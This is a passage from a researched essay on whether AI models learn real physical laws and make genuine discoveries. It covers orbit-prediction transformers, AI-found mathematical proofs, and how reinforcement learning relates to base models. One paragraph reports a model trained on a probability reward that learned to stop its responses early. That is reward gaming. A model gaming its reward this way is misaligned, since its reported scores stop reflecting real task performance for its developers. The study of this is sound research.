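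where *m*_D is the copy trained on dataset *D*. The result is close to zero if the copies consistently give the two inputs similar answers. The probe does not check whether the answers are right, because many functions of the state could fit 100 examples. Instead, it compares the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly.

The orbit network's results were far from the oracle's. The network often produced similar outputs for orbits with very different states, and different outputs for orbits with nearly the same state.

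Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to networks trained on move lists from the board game Othello. The networks' preferred next moves were legal more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network seemed to have learned little more than the part of the board information needed to predict a legal move.

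### Five formulas for gravity

A more direct test is to ask for the force itself. Someone who knows the inverse-square law needs very few examples to predict it, since the masses stay the same along an orbit. In one of the simulated systems, the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), with the star at the origin. The squared distance falls from 728 at that point to 657 by the end of the recording, so the force must rise to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

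Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets and fine-tuned it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, but a nearest-neighbour method given the true state did well with the same examples.

They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to look for a link between the network's predicted forces and the masses and distance. They ran this search on five random samples of predictions, which they called galaxies.

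| Source of the forces | Formula found (force is proportional to) |
|---|---|
| Oracle, all five samples | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the network's five formulas do not contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table doesn't quite support this, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set, so the network computed one function throughout. More likely, no short formula fits this function well, and the search returned whichever formula happened to fit each sample. Either way, the network had not recovered Newton's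 law.

An easier version gave a similar result. The researchers trained a network on systems of just two bodies with comparable masses, and showed it two of the correct outputs for every test orbit. This time the formula was *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which at least makes the force weaker at larger distances.

They also tried three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they gave them a prompt containing 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them. It mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the three formulas fitted to the predictions contained the distance. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so they failed to recognise that it applied to these numbers. The test covered only five solar systems.

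Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, asked newer language models to discover the laws of simulated worlds whose physics deliberately differs from ours, so remembering Newton's law was not enough. The models could propose several rounds of experiments before submitting an explanation and a program. This gave them a big advantage over the orbit network, which could only learn from the recordings it received. The strongest of eleven models passed half of the worlds, but consistently failed on worlds that required uncovering hidden structure.

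### Why two positions are enough

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the orbit network's failure on its design. Their most important change was to restrict a transformer to the planet's last two positions.

If no force acts on a body, it moves equally far in each time step, so its next position is 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁. This is trivial for a plain network that receives both positions, though Ziming Liu's *Physics 1* argues that an attention layer cannot reproduce it exactly. Gravity adds an acceleration towards the star. For a star of mass *M* and a short time step Δ*t*,

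**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ − *GM*Δ*t*² **r**ₜ/|**r**ₜ|³.

Newton's law of motion is a second-order equation, so it specifies acceleration. A planet's current position and velocity then determine the rest of its path, and two successive positions are enough to calculate that position and velocity.

Liu and colleagues' simulations use *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2. With these values, a planet on a circle of radius 1 could move from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. Without gravity, its next position would be (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts this by 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which agrees with the true position to three decimal places.

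The calculation works only if the strength of the star's pull, *GM*, is known. Liu and colleagues used the same *GM* for every orbit, so their network could learn it once. Vafa and colleagues used stars of different masses, so a network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly each star pulls. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the short context on an easier problem than the one Vafa and colleagues' network failed.

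### Ellipses from long contexts, forces from short ones

Liu and colleagues made two other changes first. One concerned the 7,000 bins. A network represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together in space. To find out how well the original network had learned this, they used linear probes, which look for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a known quantity. The match with the true coordinates had an *R*² of only 0.86. In smaller experiments with sine waves, the shortfall from a perfect match followed

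1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the amount of training data. Twice as many bins thus require about 2.2 times as much data. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network continuous coordinates and training it on squared error.

With continuous coordinates, small errors build up when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large training sets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

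Whether these two changes produced a Newtonian network depended on the length of the context. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the geometry of the ellipse, meaning the lengths of its two axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation.

| Positions in the context | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
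| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the networks shifted steadily from Newton's quantities to Kepler's as the context grew. Networks with long contexts also predicted future positions more accurately. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because fitting an ellipse to many points is more robust to noise. With noise of 0.1 in each coordinate, the difference between two positions is typically off by 0.14 in each direction, while the planet in the example above moves only 0.2 per step. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred positions averages out much of this noise.

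A network can also learn the shape of an orbit without reliably following the motion along it. In Liu's *Physics 2* (2026), a transformer trained on circular motion at first continued the circle correctly. Later it stayed near the circle but jumped from one part of it to another.

### Is prediction to blame?

Liu and colleagues trained both networks to predict the next position, and one of them came to represent the force. Training on prediction therefore doesn't rule out a Newtonian solution, and Vafa and colleagues' negative result cannot hold for every network trained this way.

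But the Newtonian solution did not predict better either. An engineer who chose the context length by prediction error would have picked the long context, with which the network learned ellipses. The same choice should follow whenever the network can see a planet's history and is tested on more orbits of the same kind. Planets pulled by two stars do not follow ellipses, so training on them might lead a network to learn the force instead, much as more varied symbols favoured the general comparison in Li and Webb's experiment. Neither study tried this.

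Ellipses are adequate for predicting ordinary orbits. As Liu remarks in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, almost anyone can predict the flight of a ball, probably by extending a familiar curve rather than solving Newton's equations. This approach falls short only for other questions, such as how strong the force is.

Limiting the context to two positions gives the network one important fact, that earlier positions are irrelevant. It does not reveal that the force points towards the star or that it falls with the square of the distance, and the same context would suit a pendulum or a weight on a spring. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in, which is much more than Liu and colleagues supplied.

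The more serious difficulty is that the researchers knew what they were looking for. They chose a context of two positions because Newtonian mechanics is second-order, and they found the force because they probed for it. They acknowledge this limit of linear probes, and that their network never outputs an equation. A scientist studying an unfamiliar system would not know which context length to choose or which quantity to probe for, and would choose the longer context if guided by prediction error.

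"Newtonian" also has a narrower meaning here than in a physics textbook. Because *GM* never changes, the force per unit of mass depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. The probe shows that the network calculates the pull of one star, but not whether it has learned how gravity depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not apply Vafa and colleagues' probe to their network, and they only speculate that the network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

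### What failing the probe shows

A network could also represent the right quantities and still fail the inductive bias probe. The oracle is given the masses and velocities, but the network has to infer them from positions, and 100 examples may be too few for it to learn to use them.

The Othello results give some reason for caution about the probe. Vafa and colleagues compared a transformer trained on move lists with an untrained one. On the probe's measure of how well a network distinguishes different boards, where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. On its measure of whether a network treats identical boards alike, they were almost equal. Yet after both were trained further to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, the transformer that had first learned from move lists was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Learning to predict moves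 had clearly taught it something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Across the network designs that Vafa and colleagues compared, however, those with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a clearer case in a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Other researchers had taken its mistakes as evidence that it had no coherent map. Beckmann and colleagues examined and altered its internal activity, and found that it represents streets and intersections, tracks its position and uses a kind of compass pointing to the destination. It made mistakes because its representations of different intersections overlap and interfere with one another.

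No one has examined the orbit network as thoroughly. Liu and colleagues found that it had a poor map of space, but they tested only the lists of numbers for its bins, and they accept that the map might exist in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Since the network predicts positions so accurately, its later layers probably locate planets better than those lists suggest. Its poor force predictions are still good evidence that it does not readily use Newton's law, though they cannot prove that no trace of the law exists inside it.

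### Adding physics to the original design

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the long context, and tried to improve the network by changing what else it learned. Their transformer was about the same size as the original but trained on only 100,000 orbits. In one version, it also had to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Kepler had described the same regularity by saying that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The researchers ignored this extra output of angular momentum when the network generated orbits, so any improvement had to come from better prediction of positions.

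Over 128 steps, the mean squared error, averaged over five training runs, fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units, and it fell in every run. Control networks trained to output a quantity that is not conserved had an average error of 2.02. However, they had a lower error than the angular-momentum version in two of the five runs, so the benefit of choosing a conserved quantity is less certain than it appears from the averages.

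Christou and colleagues then repeated the force test, with 25 known forces per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and averages 0 for random ones. The plain network scored 0.34. The best of nine versions scored 0.54. It predicted positions relative to the star and had also learned to predict how its own representation of a planet would change from one step to the next. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. These scores come from a single training run. They also don't test how the force depends on the masses, which is the harder part of Newton's law, because the masses don't affect the force's direction.

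## Solving problems whose answers were in no training text

The researchers who studied orbits knew which law they hoped to find inside the network. In 2026, AI models solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so they cannot have copied the answers from their training text. They may still have taken most of the method from it, though how much varies from result to result.

### Points exactly one unit apart

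In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Finer grids can give more. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance one, because 12 whole-number steps have length 5 (five across, for example, or three across and four up). This gives about 6*n* pairs. A spacing of 1/√65 gives each such point 16 others at distance one, and a spacing of 1/√1105 gives it 32.

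Each extra prime of a suitable kind doubles the number of steps, as when 65 (5 × 13) is multiplied by 17 to give 1,105. But the steps also get longer, so the grid needs more points to fit them. At best, the number of pairs grows like *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. The *C*/log log *n* term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the extra part of the exponent would do so for every arrangement.

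In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many *n*, the model had found arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ* pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The company describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that received the problem in a collection of Erdős's questions.

Erdős's grid points can be written as *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. His construction keeps this number system and adds more primes. The model's proof instead keeps the primes fixed and moves to ever larger number systems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version:

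1. Choose a number system in which each number has *f* coordinates, each of them a point in a plane.
2. Choose a prime, such as 101, that splits into *f* pairs of factors in this system. Combining the factors in different ways gives many numbers whose coordinates all have length one. Their count grows exponentially with *f*.
3. Collect all the numbers, from a suitable grid in this system, whose coordinates stay below a fixed size. If a collected number lies far enough inside this limit, adding any of the numbers from step 2 gives another collected number. The share of collected numbers that lie so far inside shrinks as *f* grows, but the count from step 2 can grow faster.
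4. Keep only one coordinate of each number. This gives a set of points in the plane, and each addition in step 3 is now a step of length exactly one.

The set has at most *B*^*f* points and roughly *A*^*f* pairs, where *A* and *B* do not depend on *f*. If *A* is larger than *B*, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. With *A* = 110 and *B* = 100, for example, it is ln 110/ln 100, or about 1.02. The hard part is finding number systems in which *A* is larger than *B* however large *f* becomes. Infinite class field towers, a construction known to number theorists since the 1960s, provide them.

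Alon and colleagues work out an example whose exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), Will Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014.

### Known tools in a new combination

People checked this proof in the traditional way. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved, to check it, and he soon convinced himself it was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then wrote an account (Alon et al.) that gives the complete argument in only a few pages. They found the original proof valid but more complicated than necessary. The model had used many primes, and Sawin noticed that one was enough.

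Most of the tools were already published. Number theorists had built towers with the required primes, coding theorists had used such towers to construct dense grids in many dimensions, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used an argument similar to step 2 for another purpose. The new idea was to let the number of coordinates grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

Sawin explains that people might have missed the counterexample because replacing Erdős's number system with another fixed one gives exactly the same bound, so there was no sign that the choice of system mattered. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and had thought of letting the systems grow, but that approach seemed daunting and likely to fail.

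Timothy Gowers proposes to measure a proof's difficulty by the total length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Someone without a hint of *k* bits can still try all 2^*k* possibilities, so short hints are easy to replace by search. The hints for this proof would be to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and use a sequence of growing number systems with primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that these are much shorter in total than the hints an expert would have needed for Guth and Katz's celebrated proof of a related conjecture of Erdős. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several of the experts thought a proof of the unit-distance conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample.

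Even the hint to look for a counterexample went against the literature, where most experts believed the conjecture. In the cipher experiments, GPT-4 tended to replace an improbable correct answer with a more probable wrong one. A model that treated open questions the same way would have tried to prove Erdős right. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics and became methodical once it reached the one that worked.

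Melanie Matchett Wood adds that the published success leaves out all the times a model claimed a proof and was wrong. She also believes the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample themselves with similar effort, but nobody had a reason to bring them together for it.

### A fluid whose speed becomes infinite

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density,

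∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0,

where **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (internal friction) and **f** any force from outside. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. A solver could prove that flows stay smooth (versions A and B) or find one that breaks down, with a smooth outside force allowed (versions C and D).

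On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that takes a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time 1, while the energy stays finite. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, so its core shrinks as it speeds up. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that the result doesn't settle the versions of the problem without a force.

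The problem is hard because the force must be smooth. Anyone can choose a motion that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equation and define the force as whatever balances the two sides, but normally that force becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure, transport and viscosity all become huge, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

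Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published much of the strategy. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains, they stack infinitely many layers of motion, each harmless alone and needing only a smooth force. Together the layers produce a singularity, but the combined force may no longer be smooth. By 2023, they had made this work with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes their later extension, with Zheng, to fluids with a weakened form of viscosity. The remaining step was to keep the force smooth with full viscosity.

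OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a group of about 10,000 agents that could run programs, exchange messages and read a stored copy of the internet. The group found it 88 hours after the first agents started, and work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. The staff gave versions A and B of the problem to some groups and C and D to others. When about 100 agents found a singularity in the Euler equations without any outside force, the staff gave that proof to the groups working on Navier–Stokes. The staff also had another program collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes Dan Roberts of OpenAI, who compared the researchers' role to that of a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups.

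GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant, as Quanta Magazine notes. Other mathematicians soon began to build on the result. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), for example, studies solutions of this type when the force is analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness.

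### Unpublished ideas and training data

The evening before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released proofs for three related problems, including a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force. They too started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that they had worked for nearly a year with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and that their Codex sessions contained drafts.

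Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. The company told him the model had not looked up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer, but adds that he is not making an accusation. OpenAI has since said that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company considers it unlikely, though possible, that its models learned from the pair's sessions after the removal of identifying details.

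OpenAI's strongest argument is that its Euler proof solves a different problem, the one without a force. However, Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and the difference between the Euler proofs does not show where that method came from. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denies that their work had any influence.

The final theorem cannot have been in the pair's drafts, because they had not proved it. But by 22 August they had a computer-checked proof for Euler that included a way to keep the force smooth. If a version of that proof entered the training data, the model had been trained on part of the missing step. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely trust these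 companies' tools with unpublished work.

OpenAI's staff had also started the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. Such a rumour can change which problems people think are worth attempting, even though it contains no mathematics.

The unit-distance proof led to a milder dispute about the use of published work. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Victor Wang suspects from the model's recorded reasoning that it used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and asks whether authors who post their work freely meant to offer it to AI companies. Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas. She says readers would assume that a person who omitted the references did not know the earlier work, but they cannot assume this of a model trained on it.

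### Elliptic curves of record rank

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Number theorists look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are both whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve there has slope 27/10 and meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), which is another such solution. Drawing more tangents, drawing lines through pairs of known solutions and reflecting solutions in the *x*-axis gives infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others in this way, leaving aside special solutions from which the construction gives only finitely many points. This curve has rank 1 because all its solutions of this kind can be generated from (3, 5).

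Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches between August and November raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. In outline, searchers start with a family of curves that all have fairly high rank and look for the rare members with extra solutions.

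Such a record is easy to check. A computer puts each of the 32 solutions into the equation, then calculates a determinant that would be zero if any of them depended on the others. The records are given as "at least" because proving that a curve has no further independent solutions is much harder. These curves were new, but the method was 20 years old, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof needed a step that the published method lacked.

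### Puzzles that have to be explored

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal by making moves and watching what happens. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

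Practice on similar puzzles could explain some of this rise. A model that has played thousands of small games may have learned to try each control once, note what changed, and test a guess before relying on it. The test puzzles would then be closer to its training distribution than they look. But such practice cannot provide the rules of a puzzle the model has never seen. The model has to work those out from its own moves and combine them with habits it learned earlier.

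The difference of almost 30 points between the two setups came from the program around the model. This resembles the experiments with rare programming languages, where GPT-5.4 did far better once it could run its programs without a limit. The scores don't show how much of the improvement since March came from practice on similar games, better general reasoning or better use of earlier moves.

### From copying text to earning rewards

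Models like these have also gone through reinforcement learning, which uses the training text differently. The developers give the model a problem, let it write its own attempts, and have a program or another model score them. In the simplest method, each attempt changes the weights *w* by

*η* × *r* × ∇ ln *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *y* is the attempt, *x* the problem, *r* the reward, *p* the model's probability for that attempt, and *η* a small constant. The symbol ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to the weights. If *r* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, this is the same step as in training on text, except that the model wrote the text and only the correct attempts count.

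This small change leads to a different optimum. Suppose 90% of web pages give a wrong answer to a riddle and 10% give the right one. Cross-entropy loss on those pages is lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 10%, but expected reward is highest when the model always gives the right answer. The frequencies in the text affect only where reinforcement learning starts. The different optimum is also why reinforcement learning can spoil a base model's calibration.

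Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, give the optimum in that case. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

*p*₀ × *e*^(*r*/*β*),

where *p*₀ is the starting probability and *β* the strength of the penalty. With *β* = 0.2, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 148. The riddle's right answer would go from 10% to 94%, but an answer that started at one in a million would reach only about 0.015%. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Some developers leave out the penalty, but they still depend on the starting model in another way, because it can only receive a reward for attempts that it makes.

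### Pass@k and what it measures

Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new therefore depends partly on what the base model could already do in many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on every attempt, and after reinforcement learning it always solves six of them and never solves the other four.

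| Attempts per problem | Base model, expected pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But given 50 attempts, the base model can solve every problem the trained model can, plus four that the trained model cannot.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when *k* was small, but the base models caught up as *k* grew. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) cites other studies in which base models overtook the trained ones, whose attempts had become less varied. Yue and colleagues also found that most of the solutions a model wrote after reinforcement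 learning already had a high probability under the base model.

A high pass@k can also come from luck. If a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Pass@k is more informative when a program such as Lean checks the whole solution.

### Getting the same gains without training

If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on answers that the base model already favours, other methods should be able to produce the same effect. Karan and Du tried this by raising the probability of each complete response to a power and rescaling the results, which makes likely responses even more likely.

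Doing this one word at a time has a different effect. Suppose a model writes "ab" with probability 40%, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 30% each. Squaring the probabilities of the complete sequences and rescaling them to total 100% raises "ab" to 47%. Doing the same at each step lowers it to 31%, because "b" is the more likely first letter, at 60%. A program that works on complete sequences can therefore choose a first step with one good continuation over a step with several mediocre ones.

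Karan and Du use an approximation because a model cannot list every possible response. Their program picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the two versions are. It repeats this many times as the response grows. It uses no reward and no information about which answers are correct.

With three models, including two Qwen2.5 models with seven billion weights, the method nearly matched a standard form of reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems similar to those used in the reinforcement learning. It did better on some other tasks, including the programming test HumanEval, and its attempts stayed varied. At least for models of this size and on these tests, much of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to come from abilities the base model already had but seldom used.

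In a more controlled comparison, Mittal and colleagues used the same training procedure with two different rewards, one for correct answers and one for responses to which the base model assigned high probability. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B reached 66.9% with the correctness reward. With the probability reward, it rose to 63.5% but fell to 19.6% later in training, largely because short responses tend to have a higher total probability and the model learned to stop early.

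On harder competition problems, a model with four billion weights again did best when trained with the reward for correctness. Karan and Du's sampling method did worse there than ordinary sampling. The reward therefore adds information about which attempts are right, which the base model's probabilities lack. But Mittal and colleagues report accuracy at the first attempt, so this does not show that the trained model could solve problems that the base model could not solve given more attempts.

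### Rewards for partial progress

Clay and colleagues varied how likely a model was to succeed before reinforcement learning began. In one test, the model received a reward only if it produced a particular film quotation in full. Qwen2-7B's success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, and Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 0.48% to 10%. A model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples did not learn it at all.

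In the other test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to find how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side factors into (4*x* − 3*y*)(3*x* + 2*y*). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, and both sets include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The model was trained either with a reward for the final answer only or with partial credit for five intermediate steps, which a second language model graded. Clay and colleagues also prepared two other versions of the model, one already trained on the correct answer and one trained to avoid it.

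| Starting model | Before | Reward for the answer only | Reward for steps as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unaltered model learned to combine partial steps into solutions different from the one used to prepare the altered model. Clay and colleagues conclude that rewarding steps can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

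Their results support a weaker claim. A success rate of 3.9% is about one success in 26 attempts, which is rare but not negligible, and the model that started at 0% still never gave the right answer, although it earned more partial credit over time. They also trained and tested on a single problem, so the model may partly have learned that the answer is 117. The test does show that rewarding steps can succeed where rewarding only the answer makes little progress from the same starting point.

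### When success takes exponentially many attempts

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a theorem that explains why the kind of reward matters so much. The theorem applies to problems with one correct response of *N* tokens, with *k* possible tokens at each position. If the base model gives the correct response a probability *α*, the number of attempts needed to learn it is roughly proportional to 1/*α*. This is manageable when *α* is a few per cent. But if the base model does no better than chance, *α* is 1/*k*^*N*, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the response.

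A thief may need up to 10²⁰ attempts to open a combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits each if the lock responds only when all the dials are right, but 200 are enough if each dial clicks at the correct digit. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu likewise prove that when a checker can judge a response after every token, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the response's length.

The exponential number is a worst case. The proof concerns a simple model in which training changes only the last layer, and most real problems have more than one correct solution. The result is still consistent with the quotation test, in which models that started with a lower success rate learned less or nothing.

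The two sides of the dispute also seem to mean partly different things by "new". Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of writing the whole solution is about one in a million, so the solution would hardly ever appear in a pass@k test, even though every step is common. Rewarding individual steps can raise each of the 20 probabilities separately, and practice on easier problems that contain the same steps may do so too.

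### How much comes from search

A model can also find a new result without learning anything new, if it makes enough attempts and there is a way to identify a successful one. The records for elliptic curves come closest to this, since there are many candidates and each can be checked quickly.

Search alone could not have found the Navier–Stokes proof. If a proof required 100 decisions with ten plausible options each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths, and the agents wrote only about 10¹¹ tokens. A model that is right 80% of the time at each of 100 steps would complete all of them about once in five billion attempts. At 95%, it would succeed in 0.6% of attempts, so 500 attempts would very likely include at least one success. A large search can therefore make up for moderate unreliability, but only if the model is already good at individual steps.

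These figures assume that errors go unnoticed until the end. OpenAI's agents shared intermediate results, so they could drop a bad idea early or reuse a good one, much as rewarding individual steps helps during training. According to OpenAI, the complete proof was checked in Lean after the agents had found it. So during the search, the agents and staff had to judge which partial results were worth pursuing.

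The unit-distance proof depended less on a large search of this kind. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people checked it afterwards. The model tried many approaches within that attempt, but it had to recognise the promising one itself. However, OpenAI had selected this success from attempts at many problems, and Litt observes that the best independent AI mathematics so far has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A single success therefore does not show how often the model would solve a problem of similar difficulty.

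### The Novelty Horizon

*The Novelty Horizon* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) argues that language models cannot make discoveries beyond their training distribution. It places a task beyond the horizon if the task lies outside the convex hull of the training data, requires causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or requires information from after training ended. The convex hull of a set of points is every point one can get by mixing them in some proportion. For two points, it is the line segment between them.

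They tested this with measurements of a short circuit whose voltage is limited by diodes. They asked a language model to write a program to generate such measurements, once from basic information about the circuit and once from the full experimental procedure, and compared the results with real measurements. The generated data looked artificial. Resistance calculated from voltage and current was typically off by 0.006 ohms in the real data, because instruments are imperfect, but by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, which is the size of a computer's rounding error. When given the full procedure, the model also kept all the voltages below 0.3 volts and so missed the range in which the diodes limit the voltage.

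The missing diode behaviour is a real mistake in physics, since textbooks explain how diodes work. The unrealistic noise is weaker evidence, because nobody can know a particular instrument's errors without using it, and a physicist inventing the measurements would also have to guess them. The experiment shows that the model was bad at faking data from one circuit, which is far too little to show that models cannot discover anything.

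The mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the general claim. If the unit-distance proof lies within the horizon because it combines published tools, as Kimuya and colleagues could argue, then the horizon does not exclude important discoveries, since people have also made many of those by combining known tools. If the proof lies beyond the horizon, a model has crossed it. Deciding between these would require a definition of what it means to mix two proofs in some proportion, and there is no obvious one for text. Even for numerical data, the convex hull is a poor boundary, because when each example has many dimensions, almost every new example falls outside the hull of the training set.

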